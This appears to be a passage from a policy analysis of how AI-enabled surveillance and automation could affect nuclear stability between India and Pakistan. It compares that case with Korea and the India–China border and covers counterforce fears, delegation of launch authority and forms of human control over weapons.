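An Indian attack on a depot holding Pakistani warheads would be counterforce targeting, whereas an attack on the city of Lahore would be countervalue targeting. Pakistan's second-strike capability depends on enough of its weapons surviving an Indian attack and still being able to receive orders. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, listed three ways to remove that capability: destroy the weapons, cut them off from their commanders, or shoot down whatever they fire.

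Entanglement, the sharing of bases, missiles, sensors or command systems between nuclear and conventional forces, makes it harder to tell which kind of attack is under way. Analysts presume that Pakistan's F-16s can carry nuclear bombs, but they are also used in conventional war. An Indian missile that destroyed one on a runway would weaken Pakistan's air force and perhaps its nuclear deterrent.

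### From better sensing to a readier arsenal

If a Pakistani planner learned that Indian software could now sort a day's satellite images in minutes, he might decide that launchers parked in their garrisons were exposed and recommend sending them into the field during a crisis. The warheads would have to go too, because the launchers could not retaliate without them. Radio links to the field might fail, so he might also suggest letting local officers fire if they lost contact. If he still doubted that the launchers would survive, he might advise firing some of them before they could be destroyed.

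Each recommendation is more drastic than the one before, and has less evidence behind it.

| Step | Evidence in South Asia |
|---|---|
| India's sensors improve | Observed |
| Pakistan fears for its forces | Partly observed, in the weapons it buys and in officers' statements |
| Pakistan hides and disperses them | Partly observed: it has built hardened storage sites and practised dispersing aircraft |
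| Warheads join their missiles early | Observed on a small scale in India, but not in Pakistan |
| Local officers receive authority to fire | Inferred |
| Somebody uses nuclear weapons early | Inferred |

Pakistan's visible fears mostly concern missile defence. In January 2017 it tested the Ababeel, a missile designed to carry several warheads, and said the missile was meant to defeat Indian defences. In 2019 India destroyed a satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor. Pakistan noticed the test's implications for defence against its missiles, according to an analysis published by the Belfer Center. No public evidence connects a change in Pakistan's nuclear posture specifically to Indian AI.

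Other countries provide some evidence for the early steps. SIPRI thinks China's nuclear build-up is probably related to worry about American conventional weapons. It also describes how Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 doctrine put more emphasis on air attacks, including by drones, as grounds for nuclear use, but Russia did not respond to these attacks with nuclear weapons. It could wait because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and could not have destroyed more than a fraction of Russia's.

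### What India can see

The fullest case that Pakistan has something to fear is *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), by Christopher Clary, who later reconstructed the May 2025 conflict, and the political scientist Vipin Narang. It argues that India has deliberately sought the means to attack Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons. The paper starts from a problem in India's doctrine. India has promised massive retaliation if Pakistan uses a small nuclear weapon against Indian troops on Pakistani soil, and most outsiders take this to mean destroying cities. Many doubt that an Indian prime minister would kill millions of civilians in reply, but a limited reply would leave Pakistan able to destroy Indian cities in the next round. Destroying Pakistan's long-range weapons, which may number several dozen, would appear to solve this problem.

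They compare India's sensors in 2003 and 2018. In 2003 India's best satellite images had a resolution of about 6 metres, enough to show a hangar but almost useless for finding a truck. By 2018 at least six Indian satellites could resolve objects 0.6 to 1 metre across, enough to distinguish one type of missile from another. India also had two radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. Its drones in 2003 could fly at most 300 kilometres from base. Its later Israeli-made Herons could reach almost any part of Pakistan and carry radar that detects moving vehicles.

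India has since launched a sharper imaging satellite, ordered 31 long-endurance American drones and approved a constellation of 52 surveillance satellites. But the drones and the constellation will add coverage only once they are in service, and India lost a new radar satellite in a rocket failure on 18 May 2025, eight days after the ceasefire.

Even a perfect satellite photograph goes out of date quickly. A truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for two hours after the photograph is taken could be anywhere within 80 kilometres, an area of about 20,000 square kilometres if roads are ignored. After ten minutes, the area is only about 140 square kilometres. Because the search area grows with the square of the delay, frequent imaging and fast analysis can matter more than sharper pictures.

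Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Lalwani's co-author, said on the podcast that the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can process, and that AI software could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. India's army has applied the same idea to conventional targets, with its software for estimating the positions of Pakistani guns and missile units.

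A drone that can circle over a launcher in peacetime may not last long in a war. Pakistani fighters and some of Pakistan's ground-based missiles could shoot down a Heron. But the air-defence radars that India attacked in May 2025 help protect Pakistan's launchers from observation as well as its cities from bombing. If India opens the next war by suppressing those defences, its view of Pakistan's nuclear forces will probably improve as the conventional fighting goes on, whether or not India intends this.

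### The dispute over India's intentions

In *India and Counterforce*, a direct reply to Clary and Narang, Rajesh Rajagopalan (2020) of Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi objects that they shift between three claims: that India is tempted by counterforce, that it wants counterforce options, and that it is preparing to strike first. An option to hit Pakistani missiles in retaliation would be consistent with India's no-first-use policy, but a plan to strike first would violate it.

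Rajagopalan also thinks Clary and Narang misread the Indian debate. Much of their evidence consists of remarks by retired officials, and a retired general who calls for a new doctrine implicitly concedes that the old one still applies. They cite Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, on the doctrine's flexibility, but Menon has repeatedly defended no first use. By Rajagopalan's count, officials reaffirmed the policy at least 20 times in a decade.

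India brought forward the launch of one of these sensors, a radar satellite, after the 2008 Mumbai attacks to watch for terrorists. That is good evidence of why India bought it, but it does little to reassure Pakistan, because the same radar can observe a training camp one day and a missile garrison the next. Clary and Narang accept that nearly all of these sensors have more than one use.

Rajagopalan's best argument is that India has too few missiles to destroy Pakistan's. Using 2018 estimates, he counts 77 Pakistani missiles that India would have to destroy, made up of all 52 medium-range missiles and half of the 50 shorter-range ones. Planners usually assume two attacking missiles for each target, so India would need 154, plus at least 20 more to deter China. It had about 60 of the 174 required. India's stockpile has since overtaken Pakistan's, but it is still far from twice as large.

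However, the calculation counts only nuclear missiles. In May 2025 India struck air bases deep in Pakistan with conventional cruise missiles, which it can use without spending nuclear warheads or breaking its pledge on nuclear first use. Conventional weapons would do little against a deep bunker, but they can destroy a truck or a parked aircraft. A count of India's nuclear missiles therefore understates the threat Pakistan faces.

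The two sides hardly disagree about whether a disarming strike would work. In a policy brief, Clary and Narang (2019) call India "far from achieving the ability" to carry one out, but maintain that even pursuing the option creates incentives to strike first. They disagree with Rajagopalan mostly about India's intentions, and a Pakistani planner would be reckless to rely on the more reassuring account of them.

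Former officers of India's Strategic Forces Command told Narang that some land-based missiles were at very high readiness even in peacetime, and that some bombs were stored on the same bases as their aircraft. Officials suggested that India could release part of its force within minutes. These accounts are hard to reconcile with SIPRI's estimate that only 12 Indian warheads are deployed, although a bomb kept beside a runway counts as stored and might still be ready quickly. If the officers were right, Pakistan might not see India preparing a nuclear strike, so Pakistani leaders could no longer be reassured by an absence of visible preparations.

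### Hiding from a better search

In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. The crews believed they had destroyed about 80. According to Clary and Narang, they probably destroyed none, and had hit decoys and fuel tankers instead. American forces had spy planes, radar and satellites, and Clary and Narang do not think India's sensors in 2018 were enormously better.

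India has some advantages that the coalition lacked, because its intelligence services have studied Pakistan's launch sites and hiding places for decades. But Pakistan has had just as long to prepare. It can drive launchers at night or under cloud, put netting over roads, and build decoys, which are cheap because a launcher is essentially a modified lorry. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that the hider does not need AI as good as the searcher's.

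A state hiding its nuclear forces can also use AI. Lalwani cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who wrote *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) and argues that AI could improve military deception enough to offset improvements in detection. For example, software that recognises a launcher by its heat and movements could also help design a decoy that imitates them. Winter-Levy adds that Geist thinks even extremely advanced AI may be unable to solve parts of the search problem, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

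Aircraft can disperse too. Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft normally use four airfields, but the country has at least 35 runways long enough for them, and one type could use dozens more. Clary and Narang estimate that India might need nearly 100 warheads to be confident of destroying them all once they had dispersed, unless it knew exactly where nearly every aircraft was.

Some precautions create new weaknesses. Putting several warheads on one missile helps Pakistan overwhelm defences, but it lets India destroy several warheads with one hit. A submarine is very hard to find at sea, but Pakistan would have only a few on patrol, and India would have a reason to attack the others in port at the start of a war. Those submarines also carry conventional weapons, so they would be legitimate targets anyway.

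The same pattern seems to hold for the great powers. In *The end of MAD?*, Glaser (2025) introduces studies on whether small satellites, machine learning and other technologies threaten mutual assured destruction. He concludes that American prospects of greatly limiting the damage from a nuclear rival are "poor and declining". If the United States cannot greatly limit the damage from its rivals, India seems unlikely to be able to limit the damage from Pakistan. But the inference is loose, because Pakistan has fewer weapons than Russia or China and much less territory to hide them in.

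By contrast, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could undermine retaliation. Winter-Levy partly agrees, and expects dangerous periods if one side's AI improves faster than the other can adapt. New software is also hard for outsiders to detect, unlike a new radar or satellite. This makes a real breakthrough harder to counter, and Pakistan could also spend years fearing one that never happened.

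### Fifty launchers

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how hard a disarming strike is. Suppose Pakistan has 50 launchers, and an Indian attack destroys each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If the probability is 0.98, one survives on average and the chance that none survives is about 36 per cent. Even 0.9 is generous, because India would have to find each launcher and then hit it, with about 95 per cent success at both tasks. A probability of 0.98 requires about 99 per cent success at both.

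The next table gives the chance that no launcher survives, for arsenals of different sizes.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | 10 launchers | 20 launchers | 50 launchers | 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 67% | 36% | 13% |

This is most of the reason SIPRI considers smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, more exposed. An attack that would almost certainly fail against 100 launchers has a one-in-three chance of succeeding against ten. SIPRI also points to a lack of variety. If a country has land-based missiles, aircraft and submarines, its enemy must find and destroy all three at the same time, each by different means. If nearly all of its weapons are carried by road, a single improvement in finding trucks threatens nearly all of them.

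Independence matters because the same conditions may affect every launcher at once. Suppose that on seven days out of ten the skies are clear, India's software works well, and each launcher has a 0.99 chance of destruction. On the other three days Pakistan's decoys fool the software, and the chance is only 0.69. The average is still 0.9, and five launchers are still expected to survive. But the chance that none survives is now about 42 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, because clear days improve the odds against every launcher together. On the other days, 15 or 16 survive on average. An Indian leader who knew only the average could not tell whether the launchers' chances of survival were independent, and he could not rehearse the attack to find out.

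Missile defence has a similar effect. In the original example, suppose each surviving launcher fires one missile and India intercepts 80 per cent of them. Each launcher then has a 2 per cent chance of getting a missile through (0.1 × 0.2), and the chance that none gets through rises from 0.5 per cent to about 36 per cent. Clary and Narang therefore treat India's defences as part of the counterforce problem, although they judge that the defences of 2019 fell far short of this ability. Rajagopalan replies that India's planned system would cover Delhi and perhaps one or two other cities, so Pakistan could aim at other cities instead.

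Pakistan can fear losing its nuclear forces long before India is confident of destroying them all. Suppose Pakistan has 50 launchers, and India has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one. Suppose also that Pakistan's planners think they need ten surviving launchers, since some will break down and others will lose contact with headquarters. At least one launcher would survive an Indian attack about 199 times in 200, but fewer than ten would survive about 39 times in 40. Both governments could do the same arithmetic and each conclude that its own position was unsafe.

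The fear grows if Pakistan suspects that India would accept less than complete success in destroying its nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing American view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so it makes sense to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible. An Indian leader already convinced that nuclear war was coming might reason this way. In peacetime, though, it is hard to see what dispute with Pakistan would be worth losing two Indian cities.

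As long as leaders think they can still avoid nuclear war, fear for their launchers gives them good reason to move and hide them but very little reason to fire them. Pakistan cannot disarm India either, so firing 50 missiles before India attacked would start a nuclear war that might not have happened, and would not save Pakistan from retaliation. Clary and Narang therefore go too far in expecting that once either side thought nuclear use possible, it would have an incentive "to go first and go massively". That incentive becomes serious only once leaders have given up hope of avoiding nuclear war, though a false warning or a misread strike might bring them to that point.

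### If headquarters goes silent

Hiding launchers does not help if nobody can order a launch. A state that fears an attack on its leaders may therefore delegate launch authority, allowing lower-ranking officers to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions.

The cold-war powers planned for how their nuclear forces would operate if an attack destroyed their leadership. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, most accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system describe it as passing launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Historians dispute how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that the country has been destroyed.

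Both arrangements deter an attack on the leadership by making it pointless. They also move the decision to people who know less about what is happening. Suppose 20 Pakistani battery commanders had authority to fire, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing wrongly during a crisis. The chance that at least one would do so would be about 2 per cent, which is very high for an accidental nuclear war.

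Pakistan says its National Command Authority keeps control of its nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that it has delegated the power to launch them. Central control would be hardest to maintain over the Nasr, a short-range missile for use against advancing troops. Clary and Narang report satellite evidence that Pakistan keeps Nasr batteries in garrisons near the border. In a war, Indian troops might overrun a battery or cut its communications before Islamabad made a decision. Automated surveillance would add to the difficulty, because radio traffic can reveal a battery's position, and a battery that stays silent to avoid detection is harder to command.

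Militants in Pakistan have attacked military bases, and Clary and Narang warn that dispersing nuclear weapons around the country to hide them from Indian satellites would also make them easier to steal. Keeping the weapons in a depot with thick walls and many guards protects them better against theft, but satellites can find the depot easily.

### The strike on Nur Khan

The headquarters of Pakistan's three military services and of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the country's nuclear stockpile, are close together and within 150 kilometres of the Indian border. On the last night of the May 2025 conflict, India struck Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, a conventional target near the Strategic Plans Division.

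India had an ordinary military reason to choose Nur Khan, a hub for transport and refuelling aircraft, because damage there makes it harder for Pakistan to keep its air force flying. Air Marshal Bharti tied the night's strikes to Pakistan's drone attacks. When a reporter asked him about Kirana Hills, a suspected nuclear storage site near another air base that India had struck, he denied that India had hit it and said he had not known of anything nuclear there. Few people can have believed that he had never heard the rumour, but the denial was still useful because it showed Pakistan that India did not want to be seen as having attacked nuclear weapons.

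In Pakistan the strike looked more dangerous. That July, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the prime minister, said the military had had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the BrahMos missile approaching Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. He had political reasons to stress India's recklessness, but his account shows how the strike could have gone wrong. A Pakistani officer near the impact might think India was trying to kill the people who control the nuclear weapons, even if an Indian officer saw the target as just another runway on a list of air bases.

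Pakistan's actions that night count against the stronger forms of premise 5. It replied with conventional missiles, and the reported meeting of its National Command Authority had no outcome, at least officially. No public evidence shows that warheads left their depots. This fits McClafferty's finding that the incentives for nuclear first use were weak. One possible reason is that India and Pakistan have roughly equal numbers of nuclear weapons. In the theory she uses, a large gap between two arsenals creates the pressure to use weapons or lose them.

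The strike was also small, and by morning a Pakistani commander could see that his country still had nearly all of its forces. If software helped India strike hundreds of targets in a day, closer to the American pace in Iran, he would have much less reason to assume that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were safe. The restraint of 10 May is therefore good evidence of how a limited attack might play out, but weak evidence for a larger one.

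### Two kinds of missile

In August 2025, three months after the ceasefire, Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced an Army Rocket Force Command to handle conventional missiles. Its main purpose is to let Pakistan respond more strongly to Indian missile strikes without using nuclear weapons. It may also reduce entanglement, because if conventional missiles have their own bases, crews and chain of command, India can attack them without touching the nuclear force, and Pakistan can fire them without involving the officers who look after the warheads. In 2026, Pakistan appointed a separate four-star commander for its strategic forces, which also suggests a move towards separating the two.

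India's sensors, however, will detect trucks but not which command they belong to. An analysis in South Asian Voices warns that rocket, artillery and missile systems can have similar signatures, and that Pakistan might mistake an AI targeting error against a conventional unit for an attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. India could also misread a Pakistani launch, because an Indian radar operator cannot tell which command fired a ballistic missile or what it carries.

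The new command could make India's targeting software more accurate, because a separate force with its own equipment and habits might be easier for the electronic-intelligence application to distinguish from the nuclear one. A careful Indian commander could then use the software to avoid nuclear launchers, but a less careful one could use it to find them.

This gives Pakistan a reason to keep its nuclear and conventional launchers looking alike. If it hid 50 nuclear launchers among 150 similar conventional ones, India would have to attack all 200 to be sure of destroying the 50. That would protect the nuclear force cheaply and effectively from a disarming strike, but whenever India attacked what it took for a conventional launcher, there would be a one-in-four chance that the target was nuclear.

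## Korea and the India–China border compared with South Asia

Premise 6 is that short distances, small arsenals and poor communication make automation more dangerous between neighbours. India and Pakistan have all three conditions, so their history can't show which one matters. Korea and the India–China border combine these conditions differently.

India and China both have nuclear weapons. In Korea, the nuclear-armed adversaries are North Korea and the United States, because South Korea, the American ally that would do much of the fighting, has no nuclear weapons. South Korea still belongs in the comparison because, as Wan notes, North Korea's doctrine allows a pre-emptive nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state that acts "in collusion" with a nuclear-armed one.

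SIPRI (2026) counted six conflicts between states in 2025, and only the one between India and Pakistan had nuclear weapons on both sides. Israel and Iran are not both nuclear-armed, since SIPRI lists Israel among the nine nuclear-armed states but not Iran.

### North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

South Korea has two plans that worry Pyongyang. Under Kill Chain, it would use precision weapons to destroy North Korean missiles before launch if an attack looked imminent. Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation is officially a plan to strike the North's leaders in reply to an attack, but South Korea could use the same missiles to strike first.

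In September 2022 North Korea passed a law on its nuclear forces, and its leader, Kim Jong Un, cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*. The law gives Kim sole authority over nuclear weapons and provides that if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance.

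38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) points out that the law has a command organisation assist Kim from decision to execution, so "automatically" probably does not mean that a computer fires the missiles. The most likely reading is that Kim would give commanders a prepared order, with targets and launch sites already chosen, when he feared that an attack might kill him. Such a system could even keep warheads apart from missiles until a crisis, but nobody would be expected to reconsider the order once it went out.

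North Korea has since written nuclear command into its constitution, and Article 89 now lets Kim delegate authority to use nuclear weapons to the state's nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) treats this as a new step towards decentralised control, perhaps because launchers hiding in remote areas could lose contact with the capital. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says that the change very probably just publicises old plans, and that the 2022 law already covered delegation. The earlier 38 North analysis found nothing in that law about passing launch authority to a successor, so outside analysts disagree even about what the law says. Either way, the constitution allows Kim to delegate to a headquarters, which is much less alarming than giving launch authority to every battery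 commander.

The law's "automatically and immediately" wording dates from 2022, but some press reports made the law look newer. In May 2026 The News presented the wording as a change made after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. The killing may still have strengthened Kim's belief that he needs the law.

### Why Korea is the harder case

Kill Chain works only if South Korea can find a launcher and destroy it before it fires. Suppose a North Korean launcher needs 20 minutes between leaving its tunnel and firing, and South Korea needs 30 minutes to detect, identify and destroy it. The launcher would fire first. If software cut South Korea's time to 15 minutes, South Korea could destroy the launcher before it fired. North Korea could respond by cutting its own preparation to 10 minutes, for example by fitting the warhead inside the tunnel and sending out the launch order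 in advance. That would leave less time for somebody to discover that no attack was coming.

These figures are invented, but the race follows from the two published policies. Neither India nor Pakistan has declared a comparable policy. India's official policy is to retaliate, though Pakistan suspects India is interested in counterforce, and Pakistan has announced no automatic response to an attack on its leaders.

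The trigger in the North Korean law is also vague. A command system could be "in danger" because of a cyberattack, a power failure or a conventional strike on a headquarters that also runs the army. If such events cut Kim off from his forces in one crisis in 50, and attempts to kill him did so in one in 200, four out of five losses of contact would have nothing to do with an attempt on his life. An officer holding a prepared order would have to tell the difference, probably with his communications down.

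The law may nevertheless make war less likely. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* says the law is meant to show that an attack on the leadership would not remove the nuclear threat. If South Korean and American planners believe that, they have less reason to attack the leadership. Ellen Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, adds that publishing the conditions for a pre-emptive strike makes North Korea's intentions clearer, though she worries about the effect of automation at lower levels of command in a crisis.

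The 38 North analysis warns, however, that the allies may doubt that a prepared order would survive the stress of war. If Kim thinks they doubt it, he has a reason to use his weapons before he loses them. His fear of losing them is more reasonable than Pakistan's would be, because he has far fewer weapons than his main opponent, the United States. SIPRI estimates, as reported by DW, that North Korea has about 60 assembled warheads and material for at least 30 more. The American stockpile is around 3,700.

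Threats continue on both sides in Korea. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) describes North Korean exercises that simulate tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts. In September 2026, Pyongyang warned that closer American and South Korean cooperation against weapons of mass destruction could trigger a nuclear response, according to *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response* (Reddy, 2026). In October, South Korea conducted its first flight test of a hypersonic glide vehicle, which *South Korea's hypersonic leap runs into North Korea's nuclear wall* (Honrada, 2026) describes as part of a push for counterstrike weapons.

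Yet North and South Korea have not exchanged missile strikes since the law passed, while India and Pakistan have. One reason is that Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border and within range of North Korean artillery, so even a limited strike on the North could lead to heavy losses in the South within minutes. Another is that Korea has no armed group like the militants in Kashmir, where an attack that neither army carried out can start a crisis. American intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that North Korea "is likely to remain deterred", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks*.

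### What the two Koreas have automated

South Korea has announced more military AI than it is known to have fielded. It put unmanned guard towers on the border about 16 years ago (StrategyPage, *Korea*, 2026). In October 2026 it opened the first of five planned defence AI centres, which will train robots to clear mines, dispose of explosives and detect dangerous chemicals. The wider programme appears to include automated target recognition for the air force and AI for command and control (Jhoo, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*, 2026). Those two uses would matter far more to Kim than mine-clearing robots. No public evidence shows that software now picks Kill Chain's targets.

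A new Defense Drone Agency replaced the South's Drone Operations Command in November, days after Kim attended a drone exhibition (Park (2026), *Seoul launches new drone development agency to counter North Korean advances*). Kim had told his party's congress in February to develop AI for defence. The South's defence minister says his forces are still ahead in conventional arms but that the North is closing the gap in science and technology (Park (2026), *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap*). He was speaking to a budget committee, so he had some reason to stress the threat.

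Korea is therefore more a warning about what automation could do under these doctrines than evidence of what it has done. The most dangerous "automatic" feature there is a legal instruction that people, rather than machines, would carry out.

### Sticks and stones in the Himalayas

India and China dispute a frontier of about 3,500 kilometres, most of it mountainous. They have never agreed on a map of the Line of Actual Control, which separates their armies, so both sides patrol ground that each considers its own.

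On 15 June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley in Ladakh, at an altitude of more than 4,000 metres. India lost 20 men and China acknowledged losing four, the first combat deaths on the border in 45 years. The soldiers used stones, iron rods and clubs because a 1996 agreement forbids either side to open fire within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control, the de facto border. Indian troops carried guns but did not fire them.

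The Indian and Chinese armies both watch their border with satellites, drones, radars and cameras, but publish little about which of these use AI. In her SIPRI survey, Saalman finds that India's official statements on military AI are mostly about uncrewed systems for stopping border incursions, terrorism and smuggling. A wide-ranging 2022 report on AI by India's defence ministry does not contain the word "nuclear". Saalman also describes a growing Chinese network of radars and early-warning satellites that feeds joint command posts. This network is meant to detect missiles and aircraft, so it would do little to find a foot patrol.

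This surveillance has a mixed record in preventing surprise. In the spring of 2020, Chinese troops reportedly moved up to the line from exercises nearby, and India was slow to recognise what they were doing. More cameras might not have helped, since troops on exercise and troops about to occupy a ridge can look the same until they move. A clash near Tawang in December 2022 is better evidence that surveillance helps. *U.S. News & World Report* later reported that the United States had given India satellite intelligence on Chinese positions, and that Indian soldiers were waiting for the Chinese troops. Soldiers on both sides were injured, but none died. The White House would not confirm the story, and if it is true, India's success depended partly on American satellites.

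More surveillance along the India–China border has not brought more escalation, probably mainly because it observes conventional forces. Drones over Ladakh find tents, trucks and patrols, and losing sight of a patrol or having one discovered does not threaten either country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's garrisons hold both conventional and nuclear missiles within reach of Indian drones, so the same drone could be much more frightening there.

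The terrain also slows escalation. Troops who come up from the plains need more than a week to get used to the altitude, and there are few roads to bring them. Software can report a move by the other side within seconds, but neither army can send a division in response the same day. This gives commanders time to talk, and after Galwan they talked for more than four years before the two governments reached a patrolling arrangement in October 2024.

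Both states also have no-first-use policies. China repeated its pledge twice in 2025, without India's exception for chemical and biological attacks. Nobody can verify such a pledge, but both countries have backed it up by storing their warheads away from their missiles, a practice that is now becoming less consistent. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has about 620 warheads and may have deployed up to 34 of them. They think both countries may now occasionally keep some warheads on high alert.

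Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report which suggested that better reconnaissance could give leaders who distrust each other more credible information, but warned that it could also expose mobile launchers and increase the pressure to strike first. Evidence from the Himalayan border offers a little support for the first idea. It cannot test the second, because neither side appears to use its border sensors to hunt for launchers.

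The India–China rivalry is also part of the chain of dyads that Sood describes. An article in South Asian Voices (2026) argues that India is changing its nuclear posture mainly to counter China, but that the changes inevitably alarm Pakistan.

### The three cases compared

The method used earlier for South Asian missile flights gives a flight time of about five minutes from Pyongyang to Seoul, 195 kilometres away. A flight between Beijing and New Delhi would take roughly 18 minutes. The two cities are about 3,800 kilometres apart, far enough for the earth's curvature to matter. Missiles based closer to the India–China border would arrive sooner.

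| | India–Pakistan | Korea | India–China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 8 minutes from Sargodha to New Delhi, 5 on a low path | About 5 minutes to Seoul, about half an hour to Washington | Roughly 18 minutes between capitals |
| Warheads | India 190, Pakistan 170 | North Korea about 60, United States about 3,700, South Korea none | China about 620, India 190 |
| First use | India pledges not to, Pakistan makes no pledge | North Korea allows pre-emption, United States keeps the option | Both pledge not to |
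| Automation in use | Air-defence networks, targeting software and anti-radar drones | Border sentries and drones; targeting AI in development | Border surveillance and early-warning sensors |
| Communication | Army hotline, slow or unused in several crises | North stopped answering the South's hotlines in 2023 | Hotlines and regular talks between local commanders |
| Outside mediators | United States, in most crises | None neutral: Washington is a party, and Russia is the North's ally | None; both declined an American offer in 2020 |

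India's two borders make the most useful comparison because India's government, doctrine and armed forces are the same on both. Pakistan and China both border India, so a shared border cannot explain why one rivalry led to missile strikes on air bases and the other, with China, to a fight with clubs. The differences that matter are in the rival and the dispute. Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons first, while China does not. Militant attacks create a public demand for revenge in India, and there is no equivalent in Ladakh. A rule also keeps Indian and Chinese soldiers from shooting at each other, so the most dangerous kinds of automation have had no part in their clashes.

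Small arsenals explain less of the record than premise 6 suggests. India has about 1.1 warheads for every Pakistani one, China has 3.3 for every Indian one, and the United States has around 60 for every North Korean one. India and Pakistan, the most equal pair, have fought the most, as the stability–instability paradox would predict. A very unequal pair may fight less often but have more reason to use nuclear weapons early if it does fight.

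Poor communication alone is not enough to start a conflict. North Korea has abolished most of the bodies that dealt with the South, yet the two have avoided a war. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has tried to make accidents less likely by removing propaganda loudspeakers and withdrawing guard-post troops, but North Korea has not responded. Communication matters more once shooting has begun, and at that point it would be worse in Korea than in South Asia or on the India–China border.

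### What proximity adds

Proximity shortens warning time, but SIPRI notes that a state may also be reluctant to attack a neighbour because it fears fallout on its own territory.

The strength of that restraint depends on the weapon and the weather. A nuclear explosion at ground level sucks up soil, which falls downwind as radioactive dust. The dust's radiation falls about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. In a westerly wind of 30 kilometres an hour, fallout from an Indian attack on Lahore would reach Amritsar in less than two hours. It would take about 13 hours to reach a city 400 kilometres away. By then, decay alone would have cut its radiation to less than a tenth of the level at Amritsar, and some of the dust would have settled on the way.

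An explosion high in the air destroys more of a city than one at ground level and produces much less local fallout. The fear of fallout should therefore restrain attacks on buried bunkers and missile sites more than attacks on cities. It should also restrain Pakistan from using its short-range Nasr missile against Indian troops who have already crossed into Pakistan. In Korea, a similar restraint may be weakening. A government that hopes to rule Seoul one day has a reason not to contaminate it, but *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the country's revised constitution has dropped its commitment to reunification. Fallout could still blow north, but a launch order prepared in advance would not depend on the wind.

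China and India are restrained mostly by policy, terrain and the limited value of the land they dispute. They are unlikely to rely on fear of fallout to keep the peace, because their capitals are so far apart.

The three cases differ in more than distance, so it helps to imagine changing only the distance. If Beijing were 200 kilometres from New Delhi and both governments still planned to retaliate only after an attack, a shorter warning would do little more than reduce their time to take shelter. If Pyongyang were 4,000 kilometres from Seoul, Kim would have longer to check a missile warning, but he would still fear stealth aircraft and submarines, and the prepared order would still exist.

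Proximity therefore adds most to the risk when a state plans to fire first or on warning, because it removes time people would use to check. It also gives armies more chances to clash, because their artillery, drones and patrols are within reach of each other. Premise 6 holds in this narrower form. It fits Korea's doctrines best and India's and China's worst. How well it fits India and Pakistan depends largely on whether they continue to keep most of their warheads in storage.

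## Human control, hotlines and agreements

The simplest safeguard is to keep most warheads in storage, which India and Pakistan can each do on their own. Many other measures need some cooperation, and each addresses only part of the risk. For instance, a hotline can correct a false belief about who sent a drone, but it will not reassure a Pakistani commander who fears that India can find his launchers.

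| Premise | What would weaken it | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Both states rely on automation | Units that can still fight with the software off | Regular training without it |
| 2. Automated systems behave in unforeseen ways | Fixed limits, and quick explanations when something goes wrong | Drone-incident channel |
| 3. People have less time to correct errors | A pause before a mistake can spread | Second confirmation in air defence |
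| 4. People defer to machines, whose advice leans towards escalation | Evidence that the machine did not supply | Checks against several sources |
| 5. Nuclear forces look findable | Less reason to fear a disarming attack | Bans on attacking nuclear sites and command systems |
| 6. Neighbours have little warning and communicate badly | Faster contact between people with authority | Leaders' hotline, wider test notices |

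### What human control can mean

Governments that promise "human control" may have very different arrangements in mind.

Human control can mean that a person approves each action, as when an air-defence officer orders each missile launch. If he takes 20 seconds to check each target, 60 drones will take him 20 minutes, and drones flying at 150 kilometres an hour cover 50 kilometres in that time. Against a swarm, he will either fall behind or stop checking. Approving each action therefore suits a few major decisions, such as a strike on an air base.

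A person can supervise a weapon system by letting it act on its own while keeping the power to stop it. One officer can oversee many more shots this way than if he had to approve each one, but he has to notice a fault before the missile reaches its target. When a Patriot battery hit an American F-18 in 2003, the officer in charge did not expect the shot and so could not stop it.

A person can instead set limits beforehand, such as the area a drone may attack, how long it may fly and what it may hit. A crew that launches a Harpy has this kind of control, since nobody approves the final dive. Limits work at any speed and do not depend on a tired officer. But the people who set them have to guess conditions hours ahead, and a radar inside the permitted area may turn out to be beside a missile garrison.

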